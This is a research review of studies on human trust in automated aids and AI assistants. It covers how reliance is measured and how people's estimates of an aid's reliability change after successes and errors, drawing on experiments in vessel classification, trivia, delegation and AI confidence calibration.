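The switch fraction leaves out cases in which the person would have given the aid's answer anyway, but researchers can calculate it only if people answer before they see the advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 reasoning questions, rated their confidence in each answer, and then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, so the researchers could see changes in both answers and confidence.

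For numerical answers, researchers can calculate the weight a person gives to advice by dividing how far the person moves from their first guess by how far that guess was from the aid's answer. Someone who first guesses 40, sees the aid answer 60 and settles on 55 has moved 15 of the 20 points, a weight of 0.75. In delegation studies, people decide whether to hand a case over to the aid. This avoids counting coincidental agreement as reliance, but people may also delegate to save themselves work.

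Researchers can also ask people to bid for the use of an aid. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price, not their bid, and used the tool. Under this procedure, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, people do best to bid exactly what the chance is worth to them. If it is worth 25 cents to someone, a bid of 30 might commit them to paying 28, and a bid of 20 might prevent them from buying it at 23.

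A person who cares only about average winnings should bid 50 cents times the chance of success, so the bids imply an estimate:

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Implied chance of success | Bid if the same success rate continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 54% | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 48% | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 42% | 25 cents |

Anthis and colleagues' bids are good evidence that more errors reduce use, but they don't reliably show what people thought the error rate was. Read literally, the first row means that people underestimated a 90% reliable tool by 36 points, even though they had just seen a summary of its results and are unlikely to have forgotten how often it failed. Participants also had to write the tool's instructions themselves, and they may have bid less because they doubted their ability to do that, disliked the effort, or were cautious with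 their money.

Other behavioural measures have the same difficulty. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often rely on flawed automation to save mental effort for other tasks. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes how a harder task can make people depend on the aid more, because they find the task difficult, or less, because they notice the aid making more errors. The agreement rate could therefore stay the same as a task gets harder, even if people's estimate of the aid's reliability falls a lot.

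### One participant, three verdicts

Suppose a participant sorts 100 emails with the help of a filter that classifies 80 of them correctly. Afterwards, they rate their trust in the filter at 5 out of 7 and estimate that it was right 70% of the time. Their final answers match the filter's on 85 emails.

| Measure | Result | Compared with | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | 5 of 7 | Midpoint of the scale, 4 | Trusts the filter somewhat |
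| Numeric estimate | 70% | True reliability, 80% | Underestimates it by 10 points |
| Agreement | 85% | True reliability, 80% | Relies on it slightly too much |

The conclusion drawn from agreement is the least secure, because the participant would often have given the same answer without the filter. Suppose they answered each email before seeing the filter's label and got 75 right, and that their mistakes were unrelated to the filter's. The participant and the filter would both be right about 60 emails and both wrong about 5, so they would agree on 65 without any influence from the filter. If the participant kept those 65 answers, they must have switched to the filter's label on 20 of the other 35 emails to reach 85 agreements, a switch fraction of 57%. A participant who got only 55 right alone would have started with 53 agreements and switched on 32 of the other 47 emails (68%) to reach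 the same total.

An agreement rate above 80% also doesn't mean that the participant followed the filter too often. On the 35 emails where they first disagreed, the filter was right on 20 and the participant on 15. A participant who switched to the filter's answer on any 20 of the 35 would reach 85% agreement, but their final score would depend on which 20 they chose. If they switched only where the filter was right, they ended up with 95 correct answers. If they gave up all 15 of their own correct answers and switched on only 5 of the others, they ended up with 65. *Knowing About Knowing* separates these cases with two further measures: how often people switch when the aid is right and they are wrong, and how often they keep their answer when they are right and the aid is wrong.

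The participant's stated estimate also doesn't match their behaviour well. Someone who believed they were right 75% of the time and the filter 70% would have reason to keep their own answer in a typical disagreement, but this participant accepted the filter's answer in more than half of them. They may have been guessing on those emails, or have thought the filter was more accurate than they said.

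### How closely the measures agree

Patton reviewed studies that measured trust by questionnaire and also recorded how often the same people used or agreed with the automation. The average correlation between trust and this behaviour was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for only about 2% of the differences in behaviour. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71.

The extremes come from very small studies. The 0.71 comes from six people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to almost 1. The average also has problems, because several of Patton's 25 correlations come from the same participants, and one study reported a significant correlation but gave no figure for a non-significant one. That omission probably makes the average slightly too high. Patton also found that people who trusted automation more spent less time looking at it (an average correlation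 of −0.31), but this figure comes from two studies with 41 people in total.

The measures can still be useful for comparing aids when the correlation between them is low across people. Participants who all use the same aid may differ mainly in how they use the rating scale, how good they are at the task and how much effort they want to save. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also found a low correlation across people. But when experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence, their term for acting on the automation's advice. Researchers who used only ratings would therefore overestimate the change in behaviour.

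A fairly high overall correlation between trust in an aid and agreement with it can hide negative correlations within groups. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found an overall correlation of 0.425. Within groups, it was −0.35 for people who saw no explanation, −0.35 for those who saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and −0.17 (not significant) for those who saw an explanation of its verdict. The overall correlation can be positive when groups with higher average trust also agree more on average, even though the more trusting people within each group agree less. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". People who check a mostly correct aid may end up agreeing with it often, which could explain the negative correlations. Jones and colleagues report a different mismatch between ratings and behavior, in which people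 often followed an assistant they rated poorly.

Numeric estimates of an aid's accuracy may predict behaviour somewhat better if researchers compare them with people's estimates of their own accuracy. In Carragher and colleagues' first experiment, the 101 participants improved from 76% correct alone to 85% with the recognition system. Those who rated the system's accuracy further above their own improved more, but the correlation was only 0.23. Asking whose help they would prefer if they did the task again separated participants more clearly. Those who chose a computer had improved by 12.9 points, compared with 5.6 for those who chose another person. Carragher and colleagues asked these questions only at the end, so participants may have favoured the computer because it had already helped them.

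## Experiments comparing people's estimates with the aid's true reliability

In these experiments, researchers set an aid's error rate without telling participants, then ask them for a numerical estimate of its reliability after they have watched it work. Researchers still cite Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang (2001), who studied an automated diagnostic aid, for the finding that people underestimate the reliability of aids that make mistakes. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites both them and Chen and colleagues for this finding. It also cites Wiegmann and colleagues for evidence that people may diagnose better with such an aid than without it. Wiegmann and colleagues also found that people grew more confident in themselves when the aid improved and less confident when it got worse. A better aid may therefore raise people's estimates of both the aid and themselves, so how often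 they override it may change less than one would expect.

The finding that people underestimate an aid's reliability doesn't show how large the error is, or whether they make it with poor aids as well as good ones.

### Classifying ships with an imperfect aid

Hutchinson, Strickland, Farrell and Loft (2023) measured people's estimates of an aid's reliability after each case. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* later reanalysed their data along with other data. Students at the University of Western Australia used a set of rules to classify the highlighted vessel on a simulated maritime display into one of six categories, such as cargo vessel, and said how likely they were to be right. The aid then recommended a category, which they could accept or reject. After seeing the correct answer, they moved a slider to answer "what is the probability that the automation's next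 classification will be correct?"

Each student did this 120 times. For the first 40 vessels, the aid was right 90% of the time for one group and 60% of the time for the other. For the remaining 80, it was right 75% of the time for both groups, and nobody told the students about the change.

Students underestimated the aid at first. After the switch, both groups' estimates moved towards 75% but did not reach it. Students also gave lower estimates just after the aid made an error.

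The experimenters fixed the number of errors in each block of eight vessels, and in the 90% condition four of the first five blocks contained exactly one. In those blocks, unless the error came last, the aid was certain to be right about the next vessel. So students lowered their estimates after an error, when the aid was, if anything, more likely than usual to be right. They had no reason to suspect this, and it would be unfair to count it against them. But the schedule means the drop can't have been a response to real clusters of errors.

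The failure to reach 75% is harder to judge. Someone who assumed that the aid had one fixed reliability and counted all 120 results equally would also have stopped short, finishing at 80% if the aid started at 90% and at 70% if it started at 60%. But recent results affected most students' estimates much more than old ones did, and people who discount old results should end up closer to 75%.

Part of the explanation may be that the averages combine very different people. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* fitted several models to each student's estimates, including one with no learning. Among students whose data clearly favoured one model, the no-learning model fitted best for 21% of those who started with the 90% aid and 30% of those who started with the 60% aid. Some of these students may not have been trying. If a quarter of a group never changes its estimates, the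 group's average will lag behind the aid's true reliability even if everyone else adjusts fully.

The group that started with the 60% aid also accepted its advice at rates closer to its true reliability than to the reliability they stated. Their behaviour matched the aid's true reliability better than their estimates did, although they may still have accepted the wrong recommendations.

### Losing reliability and getting it back

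*Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) used the same task to test larger and more frequent changes in reliability. In the first experiment, the aid alternated between 95% and 55% reliability every 40 vessels. Some students started with the aid at 95% and others at 55%, while a third group had a constant 75% aid. In the second experiment, the aid began at 90%, dropped to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 vessels, and then returned to 90% for the last 80. Unlike in the first experiment, the experimenters told students at the start that the aid had been right 90% of the time in the past.

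Estimates again failed to match the aid's true reliability at first. Students who had been through a period when the aid was unreliable gave lower estimates once it was reliable again, and Hutchinson and colleagues describe this effect as durable.

People would produce this pattern if they simply weighted all the results equally, even if they held no grudge against the aid. With the deepest drop, the aid was right on 120 of the 160 vessels, so they would estimate its reliability at 75% by the end, when it was actually 90%. With the shallowest drop, they would estimate 85%. Users also have a good reason to remain wary after noticing the recovery. If they think the aid is now right 90% of the time, but see a one in ten chance that the next case belongs to another spell at 30%, they should estimate 84%.

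More people seem to have reacted when the drop was larger. The no-learning model fit best for 47% of the classifiable students after the small drop, 26% after the medium one and 4% after the large one. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because when the aid's true reliability moves only between 90% and 70% and students have heard "90%" at the start, an attentive student whose estimates shift by a few points looks much like one who has stopped paying attention.

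Students accepted the aid's advice more when they rated it as more reliable than themselves. But after they had experienced low reliability, their stated estimates were a poorer predictor of whether they would accept its advice.

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* summarises two other studies of changing aids. Pop and colleagues had people screen simulated X-ray images with an aid that went from 100% to 80% reliability, went from 60% to 80%, or stayed at 80%. People's estimates changed when the aid's reliability did, and people who expected a lot from automation were more sensitive to the changes. Merritt and colleagues found no evidence that people whose perceptions followed the aid's reliability more closely did the task better or caught more of the aid's failures.

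Trust ratings may not reflect changes in an aid's reliability. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* compared an aid that got better with one that got worse, using 80 participants. Their trust ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, did not differ significantly between the two groups or change significantly from block to block, and there was no sign that the groups' ratings moved in different directions. The ratings don't show whether people missed the changes or noticed them and didn't think they mattered.

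### Good aids, poor aids and where people start

If people underestimate good aids because they start out expecting moderate reliability, they should overestimate poor aids, but if they do so because they give too much weight to an aid's errors, they should underestimate poor aids too. Distinguishing these explanations requires people's estimates for aids at several levels of reliability.

In an experiment with a simulated ground robot, 48 people searched the robot's camera feed for insurgents while an aid classified the people it detected as insurgents or not and marked them on a map. Participants accepted or rejected each classification. Each participant worked with one of three aids, which made one, four or seven errors in a run of roughly 15 classifications.

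| True reliability | Errors per run | Mean estimate | Standard deviation | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 1 | 84.3% | 8.0 | −9 points |
| 75% | 4 | 64.4% | 9.5 | −11 points |
| 55% | 7 | 59.8% | 9.1 | +5 points |

People underestimated the two better aids and overestimated the worst one, as a moderate starting expectation predicts, but the sizes of these differences fit less well. If all three groups started from the same expectation and held it equally firmly, the estimates for the best and worst aids would imply a starting point of about 68%, and people should have put the 75% aid at about 73%. They put it at 64%, only slightly and not significantly above the estimate for the 55% aid. Assuming that people gave extra weight to the aid's errors doesn't resolve the mismatch. Counting every error twice would explain the low estimate for the 75% aid, but it would also push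 the estimate for the 55% aid below 50%.

The middle row is weak evidence because the groups were small. The statistical tests imply that only 36 of the 48 people entered this comparison, or about 12 for each aid. Missed errors also complicate the comparison, because a participant who overlooked some of the seven errors would overestimate the worst aid's reliability whatever they had expected of it.

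The vessel experiment seems to contradict the moderate-expectation account. Someone who started at around 70% should have overestimated the 60% aid for a while, but Hutchinson and colleagues reported initial underestimation without limiting it to the 90% aid. The later reanalysis also seems to contradict it. The average starting estimate that best fitted the students' answers was 58% for the 60% group and 78% for the 90% group. These values were inferred from a model, and nobody asked the students for an estimate before the first vessel. The two groups should not differ by 20 points before they have seen any results, so some of that gap probably reflects the first few results. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* also notes that the model slightly exaggerated the difference between the groups on the first vessel.

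The slider could also explain why students underestimated the 60% aid. It reset to 50% before every answer, and people's answers tend to stay close to a number they can already see. If every answer fell short by a tenth of the distance from the 50% mark, someone who believed 90% would report 86% and someone who believed 60% would report 59%. Students would then appear to underestimate both aids, and the better one by more, even if their beliefs were correct. Resetting the slider was sensible because it made students give a fresh answer each time. Starting it at 100% for half of them would show how much the starting position affects their answers.

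So a moderate starting expectation explains much of why people underestimate good aids. The evidence that they also underestimate poor ones is weak. It rests on an error that, if the slider caused it, can only be small at 60% reliability, and people in the robot experiment overestimated reliability when it was 55%.

If people do underestimate the best aids most, they should also miss out on the most help from them. *Leaving money on the table* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 127 people who did a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid. Their use of the aid fell furthest short of an optimal strategy when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. But this comparison is based on their decisions, not on any estimate of the aid's reliability.

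### Rating an AI system and an equally accurate person

People's starting expectations are not always moderate, and they can depend on what people think they are judging. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, gave 203 online workers in the United States 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, all the workers estimated their own score. Half also estimated the score of another person, with a name such as Anna or Felix, and the other half estimated the score of an "AI system". The AI answers came from language models that the researchers chose to match the people's accuracy on each topic. Workers could earn a bonus for accurate estimates.

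A third of the workers never saw true scores. On average, they thought the other person had got 0.8 more of the 12 questions right than they themselves had, and that the AI system had got 3.0 more. They therefore estimated the AI's score to be about 18 percentage points higher than the other person's, with no evidence about either.

The other participants saw the true scores after every set. They changed their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, those judging the more accurate agents still estimated the AI's score about 0.6 questions (5 percentage points) higher than that of an equally accurate person. For the less accurate agents, the difference was about 0.2 questions.

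Whether the workers were too stubborn depends on how firmly they held their first opinion. If the gap began at 2.2 questions, as it was among workers without feedback, and shrank to 0.6 after 16 sets, then they gave their initial belief in AI as much weight as evidence from about 70 questions. A remaining gap of 0.2 implies a weight of about 20 questions. Seventy is a lot for an opinion about an unfamiliar system, though the estimate is rough because each group had only about 34 people. The workers also had an easier job than the students classifying vessels, because they saw a score for each set and didn't have to count successes and errors themselves.

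This doesn't mean that the workers overestimated the AI, because people can rate an AI system above an equally accurate person and still rate both too low. Kelly and colleagues found a clearer mistake in how the workers compared the weaker agents with themselves. These agents scored about 3 questions lower than the average worker, yet even after all that feedback, workers predicted about the same score for the agent as for themselves. At least one of those estimates must have been badly wrong, and the feedback had done little to correct the workers' view of their own performance.

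Workers also expected the AI's scores on different topics to rise and fall together much more than a person's, although the true patterns were similar. They did learn that the AI was better at some topics than others. But after the first round of feedback on the weaker AI, for instance, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their estimates had already been too low. A worker could therefore estimate the AI's overall accuracy reasonably well but be wrong about each topic, and so misjudge how likely it was to answer the next mathematics question correctly.

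Kelly and colleagues ran the study in January 2023, when most people had had little time to get used to chatbots, so the size of the initial gap is probably specific to that time. The slow correction may be more general, since participants saw the truth after every set and had money at stake.

### An aid that stays the same and seems to change

The estimates from Kelly's workers mostly stabilized after a few sets. Honeycutt and colleagues kept their system's reliability at 80%, but over three rounds people's estimates of it fell in the face task and rose in the text tasks.

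The decline in estimates among the people looking at faces is unlikely to reflect disappointment that the system didn't learn from them. Honeycutt and colleagues told about half of the participants that the system would use their answers to update itself between rounds, and added a 45-second pause for the pretended update, but this made no detectable difference to the estimates (p = 0.676). Careless viewing is also an unlikely cause, because the researchers excluded the four people who had failed to tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones often enough. The decline was small in any case, with the round accounting for about 2% of the variation in estimates.

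Their own explanation is that errors in the face task, such as a box drawn around a tree, were indisputable, and each one gave people another reason to think less of the system. In the text experiments, the system classified textbook passages as computer science or history and highlighted the five words that had most influenced its choice. Which words matter most is partly subjective, so participants may have been more forgiving.

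I find this only half convincing, because whether a passage comes from a history book is a matter of fact, and only the highlighted words are a matter of opinion. The text task also displayed reasons for each answer and had 15 cases per round, compared with 30 in the face task, and either difference could affect estimates. Forgetting one error raises a person's estimate by nearly 7 percentage points with 15 cases, but by just over 3 with 30. Shorter rounds should make estimates noisier, but they don't explain why the estimates would rise.

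Whatever the cause, the two trends make a single estimate at the end of a session hard to interpret. The longer the researcher waited before asking, the lower people would estimate the same 80% system's reliability in one task, and the higher they would estimate it in the other.

### What forty vessels can teach

Students in the vessel experiments saw 40 cases at one level of reliability before the level changed. At 90% reliability, 40 cases include four errors. At 99%, two thirds of people would see no errors, and the experiment would mostly measure their prior expectations. This is presumably why laboratory aids tend to be right between 55% and 95% of the time, which is less reliable than many people would tolerate in everyday software. The results can't simply be extended to an aid that fails once a month.

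People may also learn differently over longer experience. No student classified more than 160 vessels, whereas some laboratory studies of probability learning give each person thousands of trials. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that experts who have used an aid for a long time may stop revising their estimate unless something notable happens, because checking takes effort and they are already fairly sure of the aid's reliability.

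The invented vessel aid also made errors that had nothing to do with the vessels, so people could learn only its overall reliability. Real aids tend to fail on particular kinds of case. A doctor may know that an algorithm does badly with patients who have certain symptoms, and a phishing filter might be good at spotting fake banks but very bad at spotting fake invoices. Someone who has learned where the filter fails can override it at the right times even if their estimate of its overall reliability is off by 10 percentage points. Knowing the exact percentage may not, by itself, help them decide which emails to check.

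Most of these participants also had only one task. In some runs of the robot experiment, participants had to respond to radio messages while they searched. Their estimates of the aid's reliability stayed about the same, but those working with the 55% aid agreed with it more often, 8.5 times per run with the second task compared with 7.4 without it.

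## Experiments that track belief after every success and error

The students in the vessel experiments gave a new estimate after every case, but nobody asked them beforehand what they expected of the aid or how sure they were. Without knowing both, a researcher can't say how much any single outcome should have changed a student's estimate. Biswas and colleagues asked for both before each task, so they could compare every change in a person's estimate with the change the Beta-binomial formula prescribes.

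### One step at a time

The experiment repeats a short cycle. A participant estimates how likely the AI is to answer the next question correctly, then chooses whether to answer it personally or let the AI answer. The screen shows the AI's answer and the correct one, and the participant gives a new estimate, which is also the starting estimate for the next cycle. Because participants see the AI's answer even when they chose not to use it, they learn as much about its reliability from the questions they answer themselves as from the ones they hand over, whereas someone who deletes flagged emails unopened never sees whether the flags were right.

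The researchers inferred the strength of each participant's prior from the two hypothetical questions described earlier, which asked about the AI's next answer being right or wrong. If someone whose estimate is 70% says that a right answer would raise it to 75% and a wrong one would lower it to 58%, their prior counts as much as 5 observed cases. The formula then determines every later estimate. Two right answers should raise the estimate to 75% and then 79%, and a wrong answer after that should lower it to 69%.

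Answers to the two questions can also contradict each other. If someone whose estimate is 70% would raise it to 80% after a success but lower it to 65% after an error, the increase implies a prior worth 2 cases and the decrease implies one worth 13. Someone who says that neither outcome would change their estimate has, in theory, an infinitely strong prior. Biswas and colleagues therefore ran their analysis under several rules for handling doubtful answers. The strictest rule kept 3,430 of a possible 7,200 changes in estimate, and the loosest, which filled some gaps with a default prior strength, kept 6,560.

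### Half the Bayesian step

The 240 participants, all adults in the United States, used the AI assistant for three tasks in random order, with 10 questions in each. The researchers had scripted its answers. It was right 30% of the time when judging whether sentences were grammatical, 60% when planning a day's travel, and 90% when answering questions about pictures.

Participants generally moved their estimates in the right direction, but by about half as much as they should have. The slope relating their changes to the Bayesian ones was 0.52, where 1 would mean full Bayesian updating and 0 would mean ignoring the outcomes. The looser rules gave slopes between 0.47 and 0.49.

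At the first question of a task, the Bayesian step is roughly the change that participants have just predicted for themselves, so the shortfall means they moved about half as far as they had said they would. They may have been too cautious, or they may have exaggerated when asked to imagine an outcome, since asking people what would change their mind suggests that something should. Random mistakes in the hypothetical answers would also lower the slope. If everyone updated perfectly, but the calculated steps were 50% too large for half of them and 50% too small for the rest, the slope would be 0.80, so mistakes of that size would explain only part of the gap between 0.52 and 1.

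In *The Belief Update Gate*, an August 2026 reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues found that after ten outcomes, participants' estimates were still far from how often the AI had actually been right. Among people who changed their estimate at least once, the average error fell from 30.5 percentage points at the start of a task to 21.1 at the end. A Bayesian whose prior was worth 10 cases would have halved the error, to about 15 points. The smaller improvement is consistent with priors worth about 22 cases. People who never changed their estimate were off by 29.5 points throughout.

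These averages don't show the direction of the error, and neither paper gives an average final estimate for each task. We therefore can't tell whether people finished too low on the 90% task and too high on the 30% task, as they would if they had started with a moderate expectation. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants estimated an AI's accuracy separately for each of its two answers, "over 21" and "under 21". When the AI answered "under 21", it was right 80% of the time, but two groups estimated 62% and 58% on average. Their absolute errors averaged 22 and 27 points, so most of the error was underestimation. When it answered "over 21", it was right 73% of the time, and the average estimates were much closer, at 71% and 65%.

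Participants' estimates also predicted whether they let the AI answer. In the original experiment, with self-confidence held constant, each extra 10 points of estimated accuracy raised the odds of delegating by about 21%. Someone who delegated half the time at an estimate of 50% would delegate about 68% of the time at 90%. Each extra 10 points of self-confidence lowered the odds by about 14%. That effect wasn't much smaller, though Biswas and colleagues call beliefs about the AI the main driver of delegation. In a model that left out self-confidence, the odds of delegating a picture question were about three times those of delegating a grammar question at the same stated estimate, perhaps because people thought they could judge grammar for themselves.

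### What people carry from one task to the next

People whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate that was, on average, 3.0 points higher in the main analysis and 4.3 points higher in a simpler one. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as a departure from rationality because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since participants worked with the same assistant throughout, and it is reasonable to think that an assistant that is bad at grammar may be bad at other things.

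The correlation also may not reflect carry-over at all. People who give high numbers to everything would show the same pattern even if they started every task afresh. General attitudes did affect the opening estimates, which were 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of willingness to trust automation. When the researchers compared people only with themselves, an extra 10 points at the end of a task predicted an extra 0.4 points at the start of the next, which is indistinguishable from zero.

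But that comparison probably errs in the other direction, hiding real carry-over, because each person has only two new starts, at the second and third tasks. Someone who happens to start the second task unusually high will tend to finish it high too, which makes their start on the third task look low by comparison.

The random order of the tasks allows a better test. People's opening estimate for a task was 0.9 points higher for every 10 points of accuracy the AI had shown in the previous task, so it was about 5 points higher after the picture task than after the grammar task. People could carry over only what they had learned, and the modest fall in their errors suggests that 10 points of true accuracy moved their final estimates by about 3 points. If so, they carried roughly 30% of what they had learned into the next task, which is close to the original figure, though the margin of error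 is wide.

### Estimates that didn't move

People rarely adjusted their estimates by half the proper amount, even though the slope of 0.52 might suggest that they did so each time. In the reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues found that 67.3% of reports were exactly the same after the outcome as before it, and 76.4% changed by less than 5 points. Among the reports that did change, the slope was 0.949, compared with 0.494 for all reports.

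The second figure includes only cases selected for having changed, so it does not show that people update almost perfectly whenever they update. Suppose a participant's private estimate starts at 70% and rises by 2 points after each of five right answers, when it should rise by about 4 each time. If they report to the nearest ten, only one of their five reports changes, and it jumps by 10 points. Over the whole run their reports rise by 10 points instead of 20, which correctly shows that they moved half the Bayesian amount. But in the one report that changes, they seem to have moved two and a half times as far as they should. Dropping the unchanged reports discards the occasions on which the change was building up. Biswas and colleagues give a similar warning, and treat 0.949 as a description of the reports, not as a measure of how people learn.

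Some reports probably stayed the same because people rounded their estimates. If someone's estimate is 90% and their prior is worth 10 cases, a correct answer from the aid should raise the estimate by less than 1 point, and few people would move a slider for that. Reports changed much more often when the outcome was far from the person's estimate. A model that follows the Bayesian formula exactly left only 5% of reports unchanged, while one that combined slower learning with rounded reports left 67% unchanged, almost exactly the observed share. People may also have left the slider in place to avoid the effort of moving it, which *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests as an explanation for stepwise changes in some earlier experiments.

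Rounding can hide small changes in a participant's estimate, but not the total change over a task. A participant who starts 30 points off and has a prior worth 10 cases should move about 15 points, which would be visible even if they answered only in multiples of ten. The people who never changed their estimate in 30 questions saw outcomes that were, on average, as far from their estimates as everyone else's were, so some of them must have been ignoring either the outcomes or the question that asked for an estimate.

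### Learning from an AI with misleading confidence

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, inferred beliefs from yes-or-no judgments instead of a slider. Their 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's choice of the colour with the most dots and a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right, found out immediately, and earned a cent for each correct judgment. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so people could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

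The AI was right half the time for everyone, but its confidence followed one of four patterns:

| AI's confidence | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

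Li and Steyvers modelled what people learned with an equation that turns the AI's stated confidence, c, into the person's own estimate that the AI is right, v:

log-odds of v = b + w × (log-odds of c)

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. Baseline trust, b, is the person's tendency to believe the AI whatever confidence it states, and w is how much attention they pay to that confidence. Participants started with averages of about b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they thought the AI had a 65% chance of being right when it stated 50%, and 89% when it stated 90%.

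After each outcome, both numbers change by a version of the delta rule:

new b = b + a(outcome − v)

new w = w + a′(outcome − v) × (log-odds of c)

The learning rates a and a′ can each differ after right and wrong answers. With the overconfident AI, the average a after a wrong answer was 0.46. At that rate, one wrong answer given with 50% confidence would lower b from 0.60 to 0.30 and the person's estimate for the next 50% answer from 65% to 58%. It would leave w unchanged, because the log-odds of 50% is zero.

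By the end, participants had largely corrected for the AI's bias. The fitted values imply that they believed the overconfident AI when its stated confidence was above about 66% (the best cutoff was about 75%) and the underconfident AI when it was above about 29% (the best was about 25%). Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for. In the last 20 trials, 44% of that group were still no more than 60% accurate, compared with under 15% of each other group. Their average w had fallen to about zero, so they had stopped believing the AI's confidence but had not learned to reverse it. Li and Steyvers attribute the failure to low learning rates for w, but this nearly restates the failure, since they had sorted people by how much they learned.

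With the overconfident AI, the learning rate for baseline trust was higher after wrong answers (0.46) than after right ones (0.29). With the underconfident AI, it was higher after right answers (0.51) than after wrong ones (0.14). The rates for w showed the opposite pattern in both groups, and the other two groups had more even rates. If people simply gave errors extra weight, the rate for baseline trust should have been higher after errors with the underconfident AI too.

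Li and Steyvers think that people learned most from the most informative outcomes, such as a mistake made with high confidence, but that can't be quite right for the overconfident AI. Given the distributions they used, only about one in 70 of its wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80% or more. Most of its mistakes came at around 50%, where b alone determines the estimate, so participants had to lower b to stop believing those answers. The difference in rates may partly reflect what participants had to learn.

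### Slow learning and extra weight on errors

Conservatism is compatible with the claim that people overweight errors, because people's updates can be too small on average and still give more weight to errors than to successes.

A model can separate them by counting each success or error as more or less than one case. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) uses a related Beta model, in which a robot's successes and failures affect trust separately. The table applies the idea to someone who starts with an estimate of 70%, with a prior worth 10 cases, and uses an aid that is right 80% of the time.

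| A success counts as | An error counts as | Estimate after 20 cases | Estimate in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 case | 1 case | 77% | 80% |
| ½ case | ½ case | 75% | 80% |
| ½ case | 1 case | 68% | 67% |
| 1 case | 2 cases | 68% | 67% |

Giving every success and error half weight only slows learning. If a person instead gives errors twice the weight of successes, their estimate ends up 13 points too low, however long they use the aid. Someone who counts each success as half a case and each error as a whole one underweights the evidence overall and still overweights errors relative to successes.

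The slope of 0.52 can't show this, because it pools right and wrong answers. Two parts of the reanalysis separate them. When right and wrong answers were equally far from people's current estimate, people were slightly less likely to change their report after a right answer (odds ratio 0.88). Biswas and colleagues say that greater sensitivity to errors could explain this, but so could coarse reporting or estimates already near the top of the scale. The result also covers only how often people changed their reports, not by how much.

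The researchers also fitted 13 models to each participant's estimates in each task. A model with different learning rates for successes and errors fitted best in 26.1% of cases, second only to a model in which estimates didn't change. The same model with a single learning rate fitted best in 4.3%. This suggests that many people treat successes and errors differently, but it doesn't show which had the higher rate. The classifications are also unreliable. When the researchers simulated data from the two-rate model, their procedure identified it correctly only 40% of the time. When they added five more models to the comparison, the two-rate model fitted best in only 13.4% of the real cases. Each participant also saw only one error on the 90% task, which is very little data for estimating a learning rate.

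*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) directly compares how much trust changes after right and wrong advice. Its 75 participants tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, with advice from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They marked their trust on a line after each of 40 trials. Wrong advice lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points out of 100 and right advice raised it by 1.2 to 1.9, depending on whether the participant's own answers were right. When the correctness of those answers was the same, wrong advice changed trust about two and a half to three times as much as right advice.

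Yang and colleagues conclude correctly that failures affect trust more than successes do, but this isn't evidence that people overweight failures. With equal weighting, an error should move an estimate of 75% three times as far as a success, and average trust at the end ranged from 57 with the least reliable aid to 82 with the most reliable. If the ratings behaved like probabilities, people gave the two outcomes roughly equal weight. However, equal weighting would also make the ratio about 2 for someone who rated the aid at 70% and 9 for someone who rated it at 90%, which fits less well with the finding that the size of the steps did not differ significantly between the three aids. The evidence is weak either way, because there were only about 25 people per aid and the ratings may not behave like probabilities.

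## Experiments on which errors lower the estimate most

Participants in Yang and colleagues' experiment lowered their trust after wrong advice about as much as they would have if they had weighted right and wrong answers equally. That result is an average over all the aid's errors, and some errors may lower trust much more than others. A user might forgive a person for a mistake but not a machine for the same one, or worry more about a mistake that looks stupid than about one anybody could have made.

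### Expecting a machine to be perfect

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), in *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*, ran three experiments with nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students decided whether slides of terrain at a nearby army post showed a camouflaged soldier, with help from an aid that was supposedly either a machine or another person. They favoured the machine in questionnaires, but when making decisions they tended to rely on themselves and were more likely to neglect useful help from a machine than from a person.

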